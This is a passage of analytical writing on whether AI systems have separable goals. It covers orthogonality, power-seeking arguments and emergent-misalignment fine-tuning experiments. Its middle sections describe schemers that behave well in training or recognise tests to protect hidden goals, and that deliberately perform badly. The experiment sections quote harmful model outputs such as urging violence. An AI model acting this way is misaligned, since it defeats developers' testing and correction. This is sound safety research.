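Changing the training data can change what a system does without giving it a goal slot or taking one away. The following toy example is a much simpler relative of a reinforcement-learning experiment in a video game. A learner has to reach a coin by moving left or right. For each possible move, it receives two numbers, which are the features of the move. The first is 1 if the move takes it nearer the coin and −1 if it takes it further away. The second is 2 for a move to the right and −2 for a move to the left, so it is twice as strong. The learner multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and makes the move with the higher score:

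$$\text{score} = w_1 \times \text{nearer the coin} + w_2 \times \text{further right}$$

In training, the coin is always on the right. The correct move therefore always has the features (1, 2), and we give it a target score of 1. Both weights start at zero, and gradient descent adjusts them to reduce the squared error, which is the square of the gap between the score and the target. Each adjustment adds some multiple of (1, 2) to the weights. If that multiple is a tenth of the remaining gap, the weights go from (0, 0) to (0.1, 0.2), then to (0.15, 0.3), and the gap halves each time. They settle at (0.2, 0.4), where the score is

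$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 2 = 1$$

The learner now does its training task perfectly. But suppose we put the coin on the left. Moving to it has the features (1, −2), which give a score of

$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.4 \times (-2) = -0.6$$

Moving right has the features (−1, 2) and scores 0.6, so the learner goes right, away from the coin. The coin's position is in its input the whole time, and the learner gives it a positive weight, but the preference for going right is stronger.

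Other weights would have fitted the training data equally well. With (1, 0), the learner would respond only to the coin, and with (0, 0.5) only to the direction. It ended up with (0.2, 0.4) because the two features always appeared together and gradient descent gave more weight to the stronger one. If the coin feature had been twice as strong as the direction feature, the weights would have settled at (0.4, 0.2), and the learner would have gone to a coin on the left even though it had never seen one there.

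We can correct the learner by adding training cases in which the coin is on the left and moving to it has a target score of 1. The weights now have to satisfy two equations:

$$w_1 + 2w_2 = 1 \qquad w_1 - 2w_2 = 1$$

The only solution is (1, 0), and gradient descent finds it if training runs long enough. Moving to a coin on the left then scores 1 and moving away from it scores −1, so the learner goes to the coin.

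The learner had no goal slot before or after the correction. The two weights are everything it has learned, so it has no separate store of skills that would stay the same if we gave it a new goal. If the pair of weights counted as a slot because overwriting it changes where the learner goes, then the full set of weights in any network would also count as one, and the term would no longer distinguish one kind of system from another.

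Belrose and Pope, who regard goals as patterns of behaviour, could accept all of this. The example supports their claim that what a network does follows from its training data. It also makes that claim less reassuring, though. Every answer in the first set of data was correct, but the set didn't include the cases that would have distinguished reaching the coin from going right, and developers can leave out such cases without noticing.

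An important limitation of the example is that the learner doesn't know anyone wanted it to reach the coin. We gave it the coin's position as an input feature, whereas a system has to acquire value knowledge by learning about people. A system with good value knowledge might notice that its training was ambiguous, work out what its developers had meant, and then either do that or move right anyway. The learner can't work out what its developers meant, so the example can't show which is more likely, or how often real training data contains ambiguities of this kind. The learner also doesn't plan, so moving right is a final goal only in a very weak sense.

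### Whether the result would be a goal at all

The best reply from critics of the goal slot is that real networks may not fail this consistently. The learner goes right every time the coin is on the left, which looks like the pursuit of a wrong goal. In an unfamiliar situation, a large network without a slot might instead switch from one habit to another, causing problems without competently pursuing any goal.

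The toy example also fails this way if the two features are made equally strong. The weights then settle at (0.5, 0.5). With the coin on the left, both moves score exactly 0, so the slightest disturbance determines which way the learner goes. Its training score is as good as before, but it has no consistent aim in the new situation.

Carlsmith describes an agnostic who takes this position about AI in general. The agnostic agrees that a model reliably earns high reward in training and may act competently elsewhere, but declines to predict that those actions will serve similar enough ends to count as pursuing a goal. Carlsmith assumes coherent goals in his own work on scheming, but he lists confusions about goal-directedness among the most likely ways the whole discussion of AI alignment could be misguided.

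The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) goes further than the agnostic by proposing the "hot mess" theory of intelligence, according to which more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He reasons that pursuing only one well-defined goal is a very strong constraint, which should become harder to satisfy as a system grows more complex. Anthropic reports that he tested the idea by having experts rank people, animals, machine learning models and organisations for intelligence and, separately, for coherence. The experts tended to judge the smarter ones less coherent. These rankings are impressions, though, and an expert may judge a clever creature incoherent simply because its goals are harder to guess.

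Hägele, Gema and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, tried to measure coherence directly in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026). They split a model's errors into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

The paper associates bias, the tendency to make the same mistake every time, with the steady pursuit of a wrong objective. It associates variance, the tendency to give inconsistent answers, with failures that look more like industrial accidents. It defines a model's incoherence as the share of its error that comes from variance. Incoherence increased as tasks got harder and the models reasoned for longer. In an artificial test environment, variance eventually made up most of the error as models grew larger.

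If this pattern continues, it somewhat supports the critics' rejoinder, but the measure can be misleading. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a reply to the paper, points out that incoherence is only the share of a model's error that comes from variance. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is more than 99.9% incoherent, but this is no evidence that it won't coherently pursue goals we dislike. A rock is extremely coherent by this definition because it does the same thing whatever happens.

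A choice between two actions shows the problem more clearly. Suppose we score the safe action as 1 and the harmful one as 0, and that a system facing the same choice many times takes the harmful action with probability $p$. Its squared bias is $p^2$, its variance is $p(1-p)$, and the two add up to $p$. The variance share is therefore

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{p} = 1 - p$$

A system that does harm on one occasion in ten is 90% incoherent by this calculation. But the harmful action might be a long and well-executed plan, so inconsistency between runs doesn't imply incompetence within a run. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jakub's response to Sohl-Dickstein's original essay, makes the related point that we should ask how much a system influences its environment rather than how coherent it is.

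It may also be impossible to settle objectively what goal a system has. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, examine a definition under which a system is goal-directed to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by supposing that it pursues some goal. A mouse that heads for a piece of cheese fits this definition, but its goal could be that particular piece, any cheese or just relief from hunger. Looking inside the mouse doesn't remove the problem, because we still have to decide which of these goals to look for. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that measures of goal-directedness capture only how well a formal model fits a system. This is a good reason for caution about claims that a network "really" wants one thing. It is a weaker reason to feel safe, because the mouse eats the cheese whichever goal we attribute to it.

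*Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* gives the most direct answer to the rejoinder. It argues that a system can't complete long, difficult tasks in the real world unless it keeps returning to some target whenever it meets an obstacle. If each obstacle sent it after something new, it would rarely finish anything. The essay calls this persistence "wanting", in a sense that depends only on behaviour. We wouldn't normally say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might reasonably start to if it spat out an orange, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, even if we knew nothing about its wiring.

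A system can want something in this sense without a goal slot, and what it wants need not be what training rewarded. The essay's example is again human evolution, which left people wanting good meals, warm nights and the admiration of their friends. When people invented birth control, their behaviour stopped serving the evolutionary target but was still coherent, because they were using a lot of ingenuity to get what they wanted.

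The argument seems right about persistence within a task, but it is weaker support for the claim that a system will have the same aims in every task. A builder may overcome every obstacle to finish a hospital and then work just as hard on a casino, because clients offered both jobs. Carlsmith hopes that AI systems will work the same way, pursuing distant outcomes only because someone has instructed them to and dropping the project when the instructions change. Critics of the goal slot could therefore accept that capable AIs will be persistent and still doubt that they will have lasting goals of their own.

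To answer this, Yudkowsky and Soares need only an unwanted habit that shows up in most jobs, such as Sable's tendency to pursue knowledge and skill, rather than a stored objective that persists from one job to the next. But the habit would have to affect the system's plans in roughly the same direction each time, and experiments are needed to test whether training produces habits that consistent.

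## Which version arguments for catastrophic risk need

The stronger an argument's conclusion, the more evidence it needs. Very little is enough to show that nobody can rule out an AI catastrophe, but showing that one is nearly certain takes a great deal. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the argument in Bostrom's 2014 book, states the conclusion as existential catastrophe being a "plausible default outcome" once machine intelligence begins to grow explosively. Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, advise readers to treat the arguments they review as aiming at plausibility, not proof or very high probability. Yudkowsky and Soares make a much stronger claim, quoted by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was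 trained".

### Two premises about intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the standard argument to two premises. The first, which they call the singularity claim, is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is a version of the orthogonality thesis, which says that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

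The singularity claim is partly about likelihood, since a "realistic prospect" is more than a logical possibility. The other premise is design-space orthogonality. If "poses a risk" means only that extinction could happen, the two premises are enough, but they don't establish how large the risk is. Similarly, knowing that people ride in lifts and that lift cables can snap is enough to conclude that lifts carry some danger, but not to estimate how much.

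A reader on LessWrong pointed out that most people who worry about AI believe only that a superintelligence could be out of control, not that it definitely would be. One of the paper's two authors called the point important and conceded that the argument might not need the stronger claim. A weaker premise makes the conclusion easier to defend but less informative.

Müller and Cannon object that the two premises use "intelligence" in different senses. To escape human control, a machine would need general intelligence like ours, but greater. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. Müller and Cannon imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved program for the board game Go. To be dangerous, it must be able to think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but never think "Some things are more important than me winning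 at Go". If the program can step outside the game to consider its power supply, they see no good reason why it couldn't also consider whether the game is worth winning.

Readers on LessWrong replied that the program could have both thoughts without the second one moving it to do anything. Müller and Cannon had considered this reply and regard it as an extra assumption that needs its own defence. But Bales and colleagues point out that people have threatened large parts of humanity without first being transformed by self-examination, so it is unclear why AI systems would be different. They also avoid the ambiguity by dropping the word "intelligence". On their account, a system only needs to be very good at tasks that are useful for gaining power.

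This seems a good defence of the claim that such a machine is possible. It is a weaker defence of the claim that such machines would be common, because most reflective machines might revise a silly goal. But the revision might come too late. One reader imagined a machine that destroys all life, fills the galaxies with computers, proves every theorem about Go and then, 30 million years later, first considers whether Go matters. The revised goal might not favour us either. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, although they don't advocate that position.

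Their reading of the thesis also assumes a goal slot. They say it is crucial for orthogonality that someone gives the system its objectives and that these stay fixed however intelligent it becomes. The workshop program meets both conditions, but Bostrom's thesis doesn't require them.

### Power-seeking, premise by premise

Bales and colleagues give a longer argument that answers four questions. AI systems might seek power because power helps with a wide variety of goals. They might succeed because they are extremely capable, because there are so many of them, or because people hand power over to them. This could be catastrophic because they might compete with us for resources and try to stop us from interfering. Developers might deploy them anyway, perhaps because of competition or because the systems seemed safe.

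None of these answers mentions orthogonality. Bales and colleagues introduce it afterwards, in reply to the objection that machines with abilities like ours might also develop motives like ours, which would make catastrophic power-seeking rare. The reply doesn't quite meet the objection, because such power-seeking could be possible and still be rare. Showing that it isn't rare would take evidence about training.

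Bales and colleagues come close to saying this. They credit Ben Goertzel, a critic of Bostrom's argument, with observing that safety depends on the goals future systems actually develop, which people's intentions and the training materials will probably constrain. They suggest that arguments for risk should pay more attention to which goals are likely. Anyone who thinks the goals will be essentially arbitrary should explain why more clearly than people have so far.

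*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) presents Carlsmith's version of the argument as six premises about what will happen by 2070. The table shows what kind of claim each premise makes and which of the four orthogonality claims bears on it most directly.

| Premise | Kind of claim | Orthogonality claim |
|---|---|---|
| People will be able to build powerful, goal-directed AI at a feasible cost | Prediction about what will be feasible | None |
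| They will have strong incentives to build it | Likelihood | None |
| Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | Comparison of difficulty | Training gap |
| Some misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways | Likelihood, though only for some systems | Training gap |
| The problem will grow until humanity is fully disempowered | Likelihood | None |
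| This will be an existential catastrophe | Value judgement | None |

The training gap differs from the premise about difficulty, because even if aligned systems are much harder to build, developers might build them anyway by spending more time and money. But without the gap, it is hard to see where misaligned systems would come from, unless they understand people badly.

Design-space orthogonality isn't in the table because the argument presupposes only a small part of it. The argument requires that a highly capable system could fail to care about people, since otherwise there would be no dangerous ones. It doesn't require that almost any goal is possible. Suppose paperclip maximisers and systems with many other goals were impossible, but a machine that ruthlessly maximised a company's profits was possible. Bostrom's thesis would be in trouble, but we would be in about as much danger as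 before. The argument needs a dangerous goal that training is reasonably likely to produce.

Other recent reconstructions also combine orthogonality with premises that matter more to the argument. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) begins with orthogonality, then adds that open-ended goals lead to power-seeking, that humanity doesn't know its own values exactly, and that a system's final goals may deviate from those specified in training. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* adds that if agents tend by default to pursue something, it is at least hard to be very confident, before first deploying a new agent, that training has removed the tendency. This could be true even if the training gap turned out to be small, since people have to decide whether to deploy a system before they know how large the gap is.

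### How bad an unwanted goal has to be

A system can pursue something people don't want and still be harmless. Thorstad's example is an AI that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. He thinks the power-seeking argument requires a much worse kind of misalignment, and he separates three claims that people often treat as one.

*Goal Realization* is the claim that certain things, such as power, would help a wide range of agents achieve their goals. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of agents would probably pursue those things. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit* is the claim that they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. A mild form of Goal Pursuit is true of Thorstad, who hopes his employer will pay him every month, but his concern for fairness and for other people keeps him from going much further.

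Thorstad argues that Catastrophic Goal Pursuit would require an AI to mind human disempowerment far less than it should, or to value something else so highly that it outweighed any such concern. He accepts that training sometimes gives systems the wrong goals, but doubts that these errors will be anywhere near large enough. For example, one simple agent learned to collect keys instead of using them to open chests. He points out that any current language model could explain why this is a mistake, and expects such errors to become less likely as systems encounter a broader range of situations.

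He also asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies and refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. This is good evidence that the model knows what people value, but much weaker evidence of what it would pursue. Thorstad makes a stronger point when he says that no existing example shows wrong goals on the scale the argument requires.

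But Catastrophic Goal Pursuit may be stronger than Carlsmith's argument needs. It concerns "a wide range of intelligent agents", whereas Carlsmith's premise is that some misaligned systems will seek power. If one such system became powerful enough, it could cause a catastrophe even if most others had the scruples Thorstad describes. The argument would need many power-seeking systems only if AI systems could keep one another in check.

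### From the digits of pi to the first superintelligence

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom moves from what is possible to what may happen. He warns that we can't "blithely assume" that a superintelligence will share the values we associate with wisdom, such as benevolence. He writes that building one that cares only about calculating pi is no less possible, and "in fact technically a lot easier". This suggests to him that, without a special effort, the first superintelligence may have "some such random or reductionistic final goal".

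Belrose thinks the surrounding chapters, on the most straightforward reading, commit a "possibility-therefore-probability fallacy". She says the orthogonality thesis is such a weak claim that Bostrom would otherwise have had little need to mention it. One of her critics on LessWrong replied that the passage makes two separate claims: the thesis, which rules out the blithe assumption, and the claim that a simple goal is technically easier to build, which is what makes strange goals more likely. The critic thought the second claim was wrong, which is a different fault from the one Belrose alleges. The critic also partly blamed Bostrom for misunderstandings, because he could have explicitly warned readers against the fallacy.

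The critic seems right about the passage. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* makes the broader charge that, in conversation, people defend the claim that unfriendly AI is possible, then talk as if they had shown that there is a substantial chance of it, or even that intelligence and motives are unrelated. The author doesn't think Bostrom or Armstrong meant to mislead anyone. After running two small polls with conflicting results, the author guessed that between 20% and 80% of effective altruists who know the thesis take it to mean that intelligence and motives are independent, a range so wide that it is unclear how common this reading is.

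The post's better evidence comes from what people have written. It quotes the philosopher William MacAskill, who describes the scenario in *Superintelligence* and adds that "almost certainly" the AI's aims would differ from humanity's. The argument map mentioned earlier also combines two readings. It defines the thesis as the claim that cognitive abilities are "largely independent from" final goals and "do not determine" them. The first phrase suggests training independence, while the second is close to Bostrom's original claim.

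Bostrom's conclusion about the first superintelligence depends on what is technically easier, so it matters how developers would build the machine. If a programmer has to write the goal down, calculating pi is a much easier goal to specify than promoting human welfare, because a formula for pi fits on one line and nobody knows how to write one for human welfare. But this argument is about filling a goal slot. When developers train a network instead, the length of the formula matters much less than whether they can find training tasks that produce both the goal and the intelligence.

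*The orthogonality question is an engineering question* argues that narrow objectives have done badly at producing general intelligence. Protein-folding models only fold proteins, and chess engines model nothing beyond the board. If narrow training is too limited to produce general intelligence, a developer who rewarded a network only for digits of pi would probably get a program that only calculates them. This weakens Bostrom's premise, but it doesn't rule out strange goals. A network trained on thousands of varied tasks might become generally intelligent and still end up with a final goal that nobody intended.

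*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* suggests that most general AIs may have motives compatible with human life if giving an AI such motives isn't vastly harder than giving it others, because hardly any developers want to wipe out humanity. This argument is also about likelihood, and it relies on a guess about how hard it is to give an AI those motives.

Yudkowsky and Soares base their stronger prediction on different grounds. They compare training to natural selection, which produced people with tastes nobody could have predicted from the pressure to reproduce. Barnett and colleagues object that natural selection could shape brains only through the genome, which contains little information compared with a brain and nothing a person learns during life, whereas gradient descent adjusts every weight directly. They think upbringing is a better comparison, because a child raised where everyone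 regards lending at interest as immoral will very probably come to agree.

Barnett and colleagues also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares can explain away any good behaviour as an act. They give the example of a colleague who brings home-made biscuits to the office. It is logically possible that the colleague plans to poison everyone, but nobody should believe this without specific evidence. The comparison is fair to a point, but we have a great deal of experience of colleagues and none of superintelligences. One reader added that an AI's preferences could be dangerous without being alien, because a selfish human who became superintelligent might be a disaster too. So even if Barnett and colleagues are right that training gives AI systems recognisably human motives, there would still be a training gap if some of those motives were bad.

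### What a correlation leaves out

Many well-informed systems can be unsafe even if training independence is false. Suppose developers train 100 systems, half of which have good knowledge of human values, and a system is "unsafe" if it pursues something people don't want.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Good value knowledge | 40 | 10 |
| Poor value knowledge | 10 | 40 |

We can measure the association with the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no properties. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no correlation. We multiply the numbers on each diagonal, subtract one product from the other, and divide by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals:

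$$\phi = \frac{40 \times 40 - 10 \times 10}{\sqrt{50 \times 50 \times 50 \times 50}} = \frac{1500}{2500} = 0.6$$

Belrose and Heylighen would be right that values follow knowledge in this case. As a system's value knowledge improves, the chance that it is unsafe falls from 80% to 20%. But developers who trained only well-informed systems would still find that one in five was unsafe, so an argument for danger doesn't need training independence.

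Now suppose that 49 of the 50 systems in each group are safe:

$$\phi = \frac{49 \times 1 - 1 \times 49}{\sqrt{50 \times 50 \times 98 \times 2}} = 0$$

In this case, how well a system understands people is uncorrelated with whether it is safe, so training independence is true, but only 2% of the systems are unsafe. If only 10 of the 50 systems in each group were safe, the correlation would still be zero, but 80% would be unsafe. The danger depends on how many systems fail, which we can't infer from the correlation because it reflects the difference between the two groups.

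Whether 2% is a low rate depends on how much damage one failure does. If companies deployed 100 separately trained systems, each with an independent 2% chance of being unsafe, the chance that at least one was unsafe would be

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$$

With a failure rate of one in a million, the chance would be about one in 10,000, and the correlation could still be zero. So training independence isn't enough to establish danger, and the argument also needs a separate estimate of the failure rate.

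Developers also don't deploy everything they train, as Carlsmith's premise about systems that look attractive to deploy suggests. Suppose they test the 50 well-informed systems in the first example, keep the 40 safe ones, and catch nine of the ten unsafe ones. Only one of the 41 deployed systems is then unsafe, or about 2.4%. But if all ten are schemers that recognise the tests and behave well until testing ends, the developers will deploy all 50, and 20% of the deployed systems will be unsafe. This is one reason arguments about scheming matter so much in the debate, and some of them do depend on a goal slot.

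### Arguments that depend on a slot

An argument depends on separability when it requires a system's goal to stay the same while its abilities improve, or its abilities to stay the same while its goal changes. The cancer example that Thorstad tried on GPT-4o partly depends on separability. It comes from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer quickly and so gives every living person tumours for use in medical trials. This could easily happen in a planner, because the instruction goes into the slot exactly as written, while all the machine's knowledge of what people would think of the plan stays in the engine. Thorstad objects that we can't assume a superintelligence would need to receive its goals in such a primitive way.

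*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* similarly calls the paperclip maximiser scenario highly unrealistic. That criticism is reasonable if a user types in a goal and the machine pursues it regardless of everything else it has learned, but it doesn't apply if training itself produces the wrong goal, as happened with the learner that went right instead of towards the coin.

Some people also think of the risk as a deadline. They think capabilities improve steadily, independently of goals, and safety researchers must work out which goals to give the machines before they become too powerful. A critic of the classic arguments objects that goals and capabilities usually develop together. A programmer might have made the chess program Deep Blue try to lose by inserting a minus sign, although it would probably have been worse at losing than at winning. In a network trained by reward, however, most changes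 affect both the system's goals and how well it pursues them.

Another participant answered that this could count against one version of the orthogonality thesis but be an even bigger problem for alignment. If training produces goals and abilities together, developers may know exactly which goal they want and still be unable to give it to a capable system, because the only training that makes the system capable gives it a different goal. So the deadline story is weaker without a goal slot, but its conclusion may be no weaker.

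The clearest example is the explanation of why a schemer would behave well during training. In what Carlsmith calls the classic goal-guarding story, an AI wants something that it can achieve only after training. It expects training to change this goal if it behaves badly, so it earns as much reward as it can, keeps the goal, and pursues it later with more power. This works only if good behaviour protects the goal. The extreme version of that assumption, the *crystallization hypothesis*, is that a model's goals basically stop changing once it starts earning reward as part of such a plan.

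With a goal slot, this sounds reasonable. Let $g$ stand for the contents of the slot, $e$ for the engine and $R$ for the reward. A paperclip maximiser that sees reward as its route to future power is already aiming all its abilities at reward, so changing $g$ can't improve its aim. Improving its skills would still earn it more. In symbols,

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial g} = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\partial R}{\partial e} \neq 0$$

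Gradient descent follows these slopes, so it would go on improving the engine and leave the slot alone.

Even a schemer's goal could change during training. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with observing that many different goals would give a schemer the same reason to behave. A plan to make staples later earns as much reward as a plan to make paperclips later, so the reward doesn't prevent one goal from changing into the other. Other influences on the weights, such as a penalty for large weights, might cause that change. Carlsmith guesses that a paperclip maximiser wouldn't try to scheme in this way if it expected to become a staple maximiser anyway.

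The hypothesis becomes much more doubtful if there is no slot. Carlsmith imagines that a trillionaire offers an altruist billions of dollars to stack bricks in the desert for a million years. Throughout, a machine adjusts all the neurons in his brain, making whatever he just did more likely when he stacks better than expected and less likely when he stacks worse. If his values were in a slot, he could protect them by stacking as well as possible, then collect the money and give it away. Carlsmith thinks the altruist might instead learn to love the intricacies of good brick-stacking and feel revulsion at a badly laid brick. The machine would have trouble improving his skill without affecting what he cares about, because the same habits of attention contribute to both.

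Training can leave a goal unchanged even when the goal is spread across many weights. Suppose, as a toy example, that the altruist's skill is $w_1 + w_2$ and training raises both weights equally, from (3, 1) to (8, 6). His skill rises from 4 to 14. If his concern for others is $w_1 - w_2$, it stays at 2. If it is $20 - w_1 - w_2$, it falls from 16 to 6. His concern depends on both weights in each case, so we can't tell from the shared weights alone whether the changes that improve his skill also change his concern. In the first case, someone who found the right combination of weights could also change his concern without affecting his skill, so his mind would be more separable than it looked.

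A looser version of the goal-guarding hypothesis allows goals to change, as long as they remain similar enough for the AI to want its future self to have power. If training turned a paperclip maximiser into a blue-paperclip maximiser, the new AI would waste some resources on making the paperclips blue, but the original might still consider the plan worthwhile. Carlsmith isn't sure how much goals would change, but he suspects they would change a lot if training optimises hard for the last bit of reward. With less pressure, someone like Bob on the factory farm might become hardened to the animals in front of him and still donate his wages at the end.

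An AI might also try to guard its goals more directly, by checking whether they have changed and deliberately performing badly if they have. Training would then tend to preserve the goals, because changing them would hurt performance. But training could instead remove the checking behavior, and Carlsmith thinks such schemes would be hard to carry out for any model that isn't wildly superhuman.

Scheming could make sense even if it is unlikely to succeed, as long as the alternatives are worse. An altruist trapped in the desert might keep stacking bricks because he expects an escape attempt to fail and lead the machine to change him even more. If he ended up caring only about bricks, he would no longer be a schemer by the time the trillionaire paid him. That would please a trillionaire who wanted bricks, but developers whose reward had failed to capture what they wanted would have a system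 sincerely devoted to the wrong thing.

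## Experiments that change what a model pursues

The trillionaire's machine improved the altruist's skill and may also have changed what he cared about. Researchers can try the opposite with language models by changing what a model pursues and checking whether its knowledge and skills stay the same, as they would in a system with a goal slot.

### Six thousand pieces of unsafe code

In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model a little further on a small set of examples. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) describes the data as 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each paired with an answer that contained vulnerable code.

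Afterwards, the model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and advocated wiping out humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*).

Betley and colleagues had a second model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, so gibberish didn't count. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that, by this measure, 20% of the answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, as were 6% of the answers to 48 questions fixed in advance.

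The most informative control used the same vulnerable code but presented it as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, which suggests that the model was responding to the code's apparent purpose as well as its content. But this contrast may depend on the model. When Nadaf repeated the comparison on a smaller model with 14 billion weights, the versions trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0% for the versions trained on the course material.

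Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect with bad advice. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers about any one subject, such as health, law or car maintenance, made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning it on correct answers didn't. One model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money. A version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training changed about as much as the ordinary one, so the fine-tuning must do more than remove learned refusals.

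They also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, by rewarding a different OpenAI model for wrong answers. A reward carries much less information than a written example, so they infer that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents something like it.

### What happened to the models' abilities

Domingues and colleagues measured misalignment and ability separately, since a rate of misaligned answers doesn't show whether a model kept its abilities. They fine-tuned eight openly available models on 13 datasets, then tested each for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination, flattery and dangerous advice. They left out test questions on the same subject as the fine-tuning data. For 12 of the datasets they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers, and the controls hardly changed.

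Some behaviours were already common before fine-tuning, which left less room for them to increase. The study therefore reports each increase as a share of the room available. If $r$ is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and $r'$ the rate afterwards, the shift is

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

For example, a rise from 10% to 37% is a shift of $0.27/0.90 = 0.3$. The table gives the average shift over all eight behaviours and the shift for deception alone. It also gives the changes, in percentage points, in the average score on three ability tests (general knowledge, numerical reasoning and following instructions) and in the share of coherent answers.

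| Model | Average shift | Deception shift | Ability | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
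| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Llama-3.3-70B behaved much worse after fine-tuning but lost less than two points on the ability tests, and three other models behaved clearly worse while scoring slightly higher on those tests. This is roughly what separability predicts. However, every model also became less coherent, which is itself a loss of skill. Ministral's behaviour changed the most, but it also lost the most ability, so part of its bad score may come from knowing less. Hallucination is one of the eight behaviours scored, and a model can give a false answer because of ignorance or indifference to the truth.

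The last row is hard to interpret. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual architecture, and the fine-tuning method left part of it untouched in most layers, so bad data might have had more effect with a different method. Each combination of model and dataset also had only one training run, so we don't know how much the results would vary between runs.

None of the three ability tests measures value knowledge, but an experiment by Wang and colleagues gives some indirect evidence about it. They took the GPT-4o model that had learned to write insecure code and fine-tuned it again on about 120 examples of secure code. Misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead reduced them to 0.5%. The secure code examples are very unlikely to have taught the model why people object to robbery and murder, so it probably had this knowledge all along.

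### Turning a persona up and down

If so little data can change a model's conduct and change it back, we might hope to find what has changed inside it. Researchers look for this in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes a text. A concept usually isn't in one of these numbers but in a direction, which is a particular combination of many of them. *Steering* means adding a multiple of that combination while the model runs:

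$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations at one layer of the network, $v$ is the direction, and $\alpha$ determines how far the researchers push the activations along it. A negative $\alpha$ pushes them in the opposite direction, and the weights don't change in either case.

Wang and colleagues used a second network to break GPT-4o's activations down into about 2.1 million directions, or features, many of which a person can interpret. They picked the 1,000 that had increased most after training on bad advice and steered with each in turn. The feature that controlled misalignment most strongly, which they named the "toxic persona", is usually active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several of the others respond to sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned versions made them behave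 better. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that subtracting the feature almost completely corrected the model trained on insecure code, but not the one trained on bad legal information.

The researchers' explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from human text. Training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, and those characters have other bad habits. After OpenAI rewarded reasoning models for bad answers, the models sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning, which is quite direct evidence for this explanation.

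A later post, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, looked instead at features that had become weaker. The one that weakened most is active at the start of the assistant's replies and seems to represent ChatGPT's usual manner. Turning it back up brought misaligned answers below 1% in every misaligned model, with incoherence also below 1%. But many of the features that best restored good behaviour caused little bad behaviour when turned down in the original model, so the good and bad personas are not simply two ends of one scale.

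Nadaf looked for persona directions before any harmful training. He ran a 14-billion-weight model on the same responses twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as careful, and recorded how its activations differed. He then trained the model on bad advice while removing those directions from its activations. None of its answers were misaligned, compared with 27.7% when it was trained without the removal. Removing random directions instead made no difference. Adding the persona directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

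This looks like strong evidence for a separable part, but Nadaf also reports problems with that reading. The intervention that prevented broad misalignment also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour in its training data, and the methods that worked during training measurably reduced the model's abilities. Three attempts to remove the disposition after training by editing the weights failed. In one, about 97% of the relevant pattern formed again in the same directions he had cleared. These results come from a single model, so they may not hold for others.

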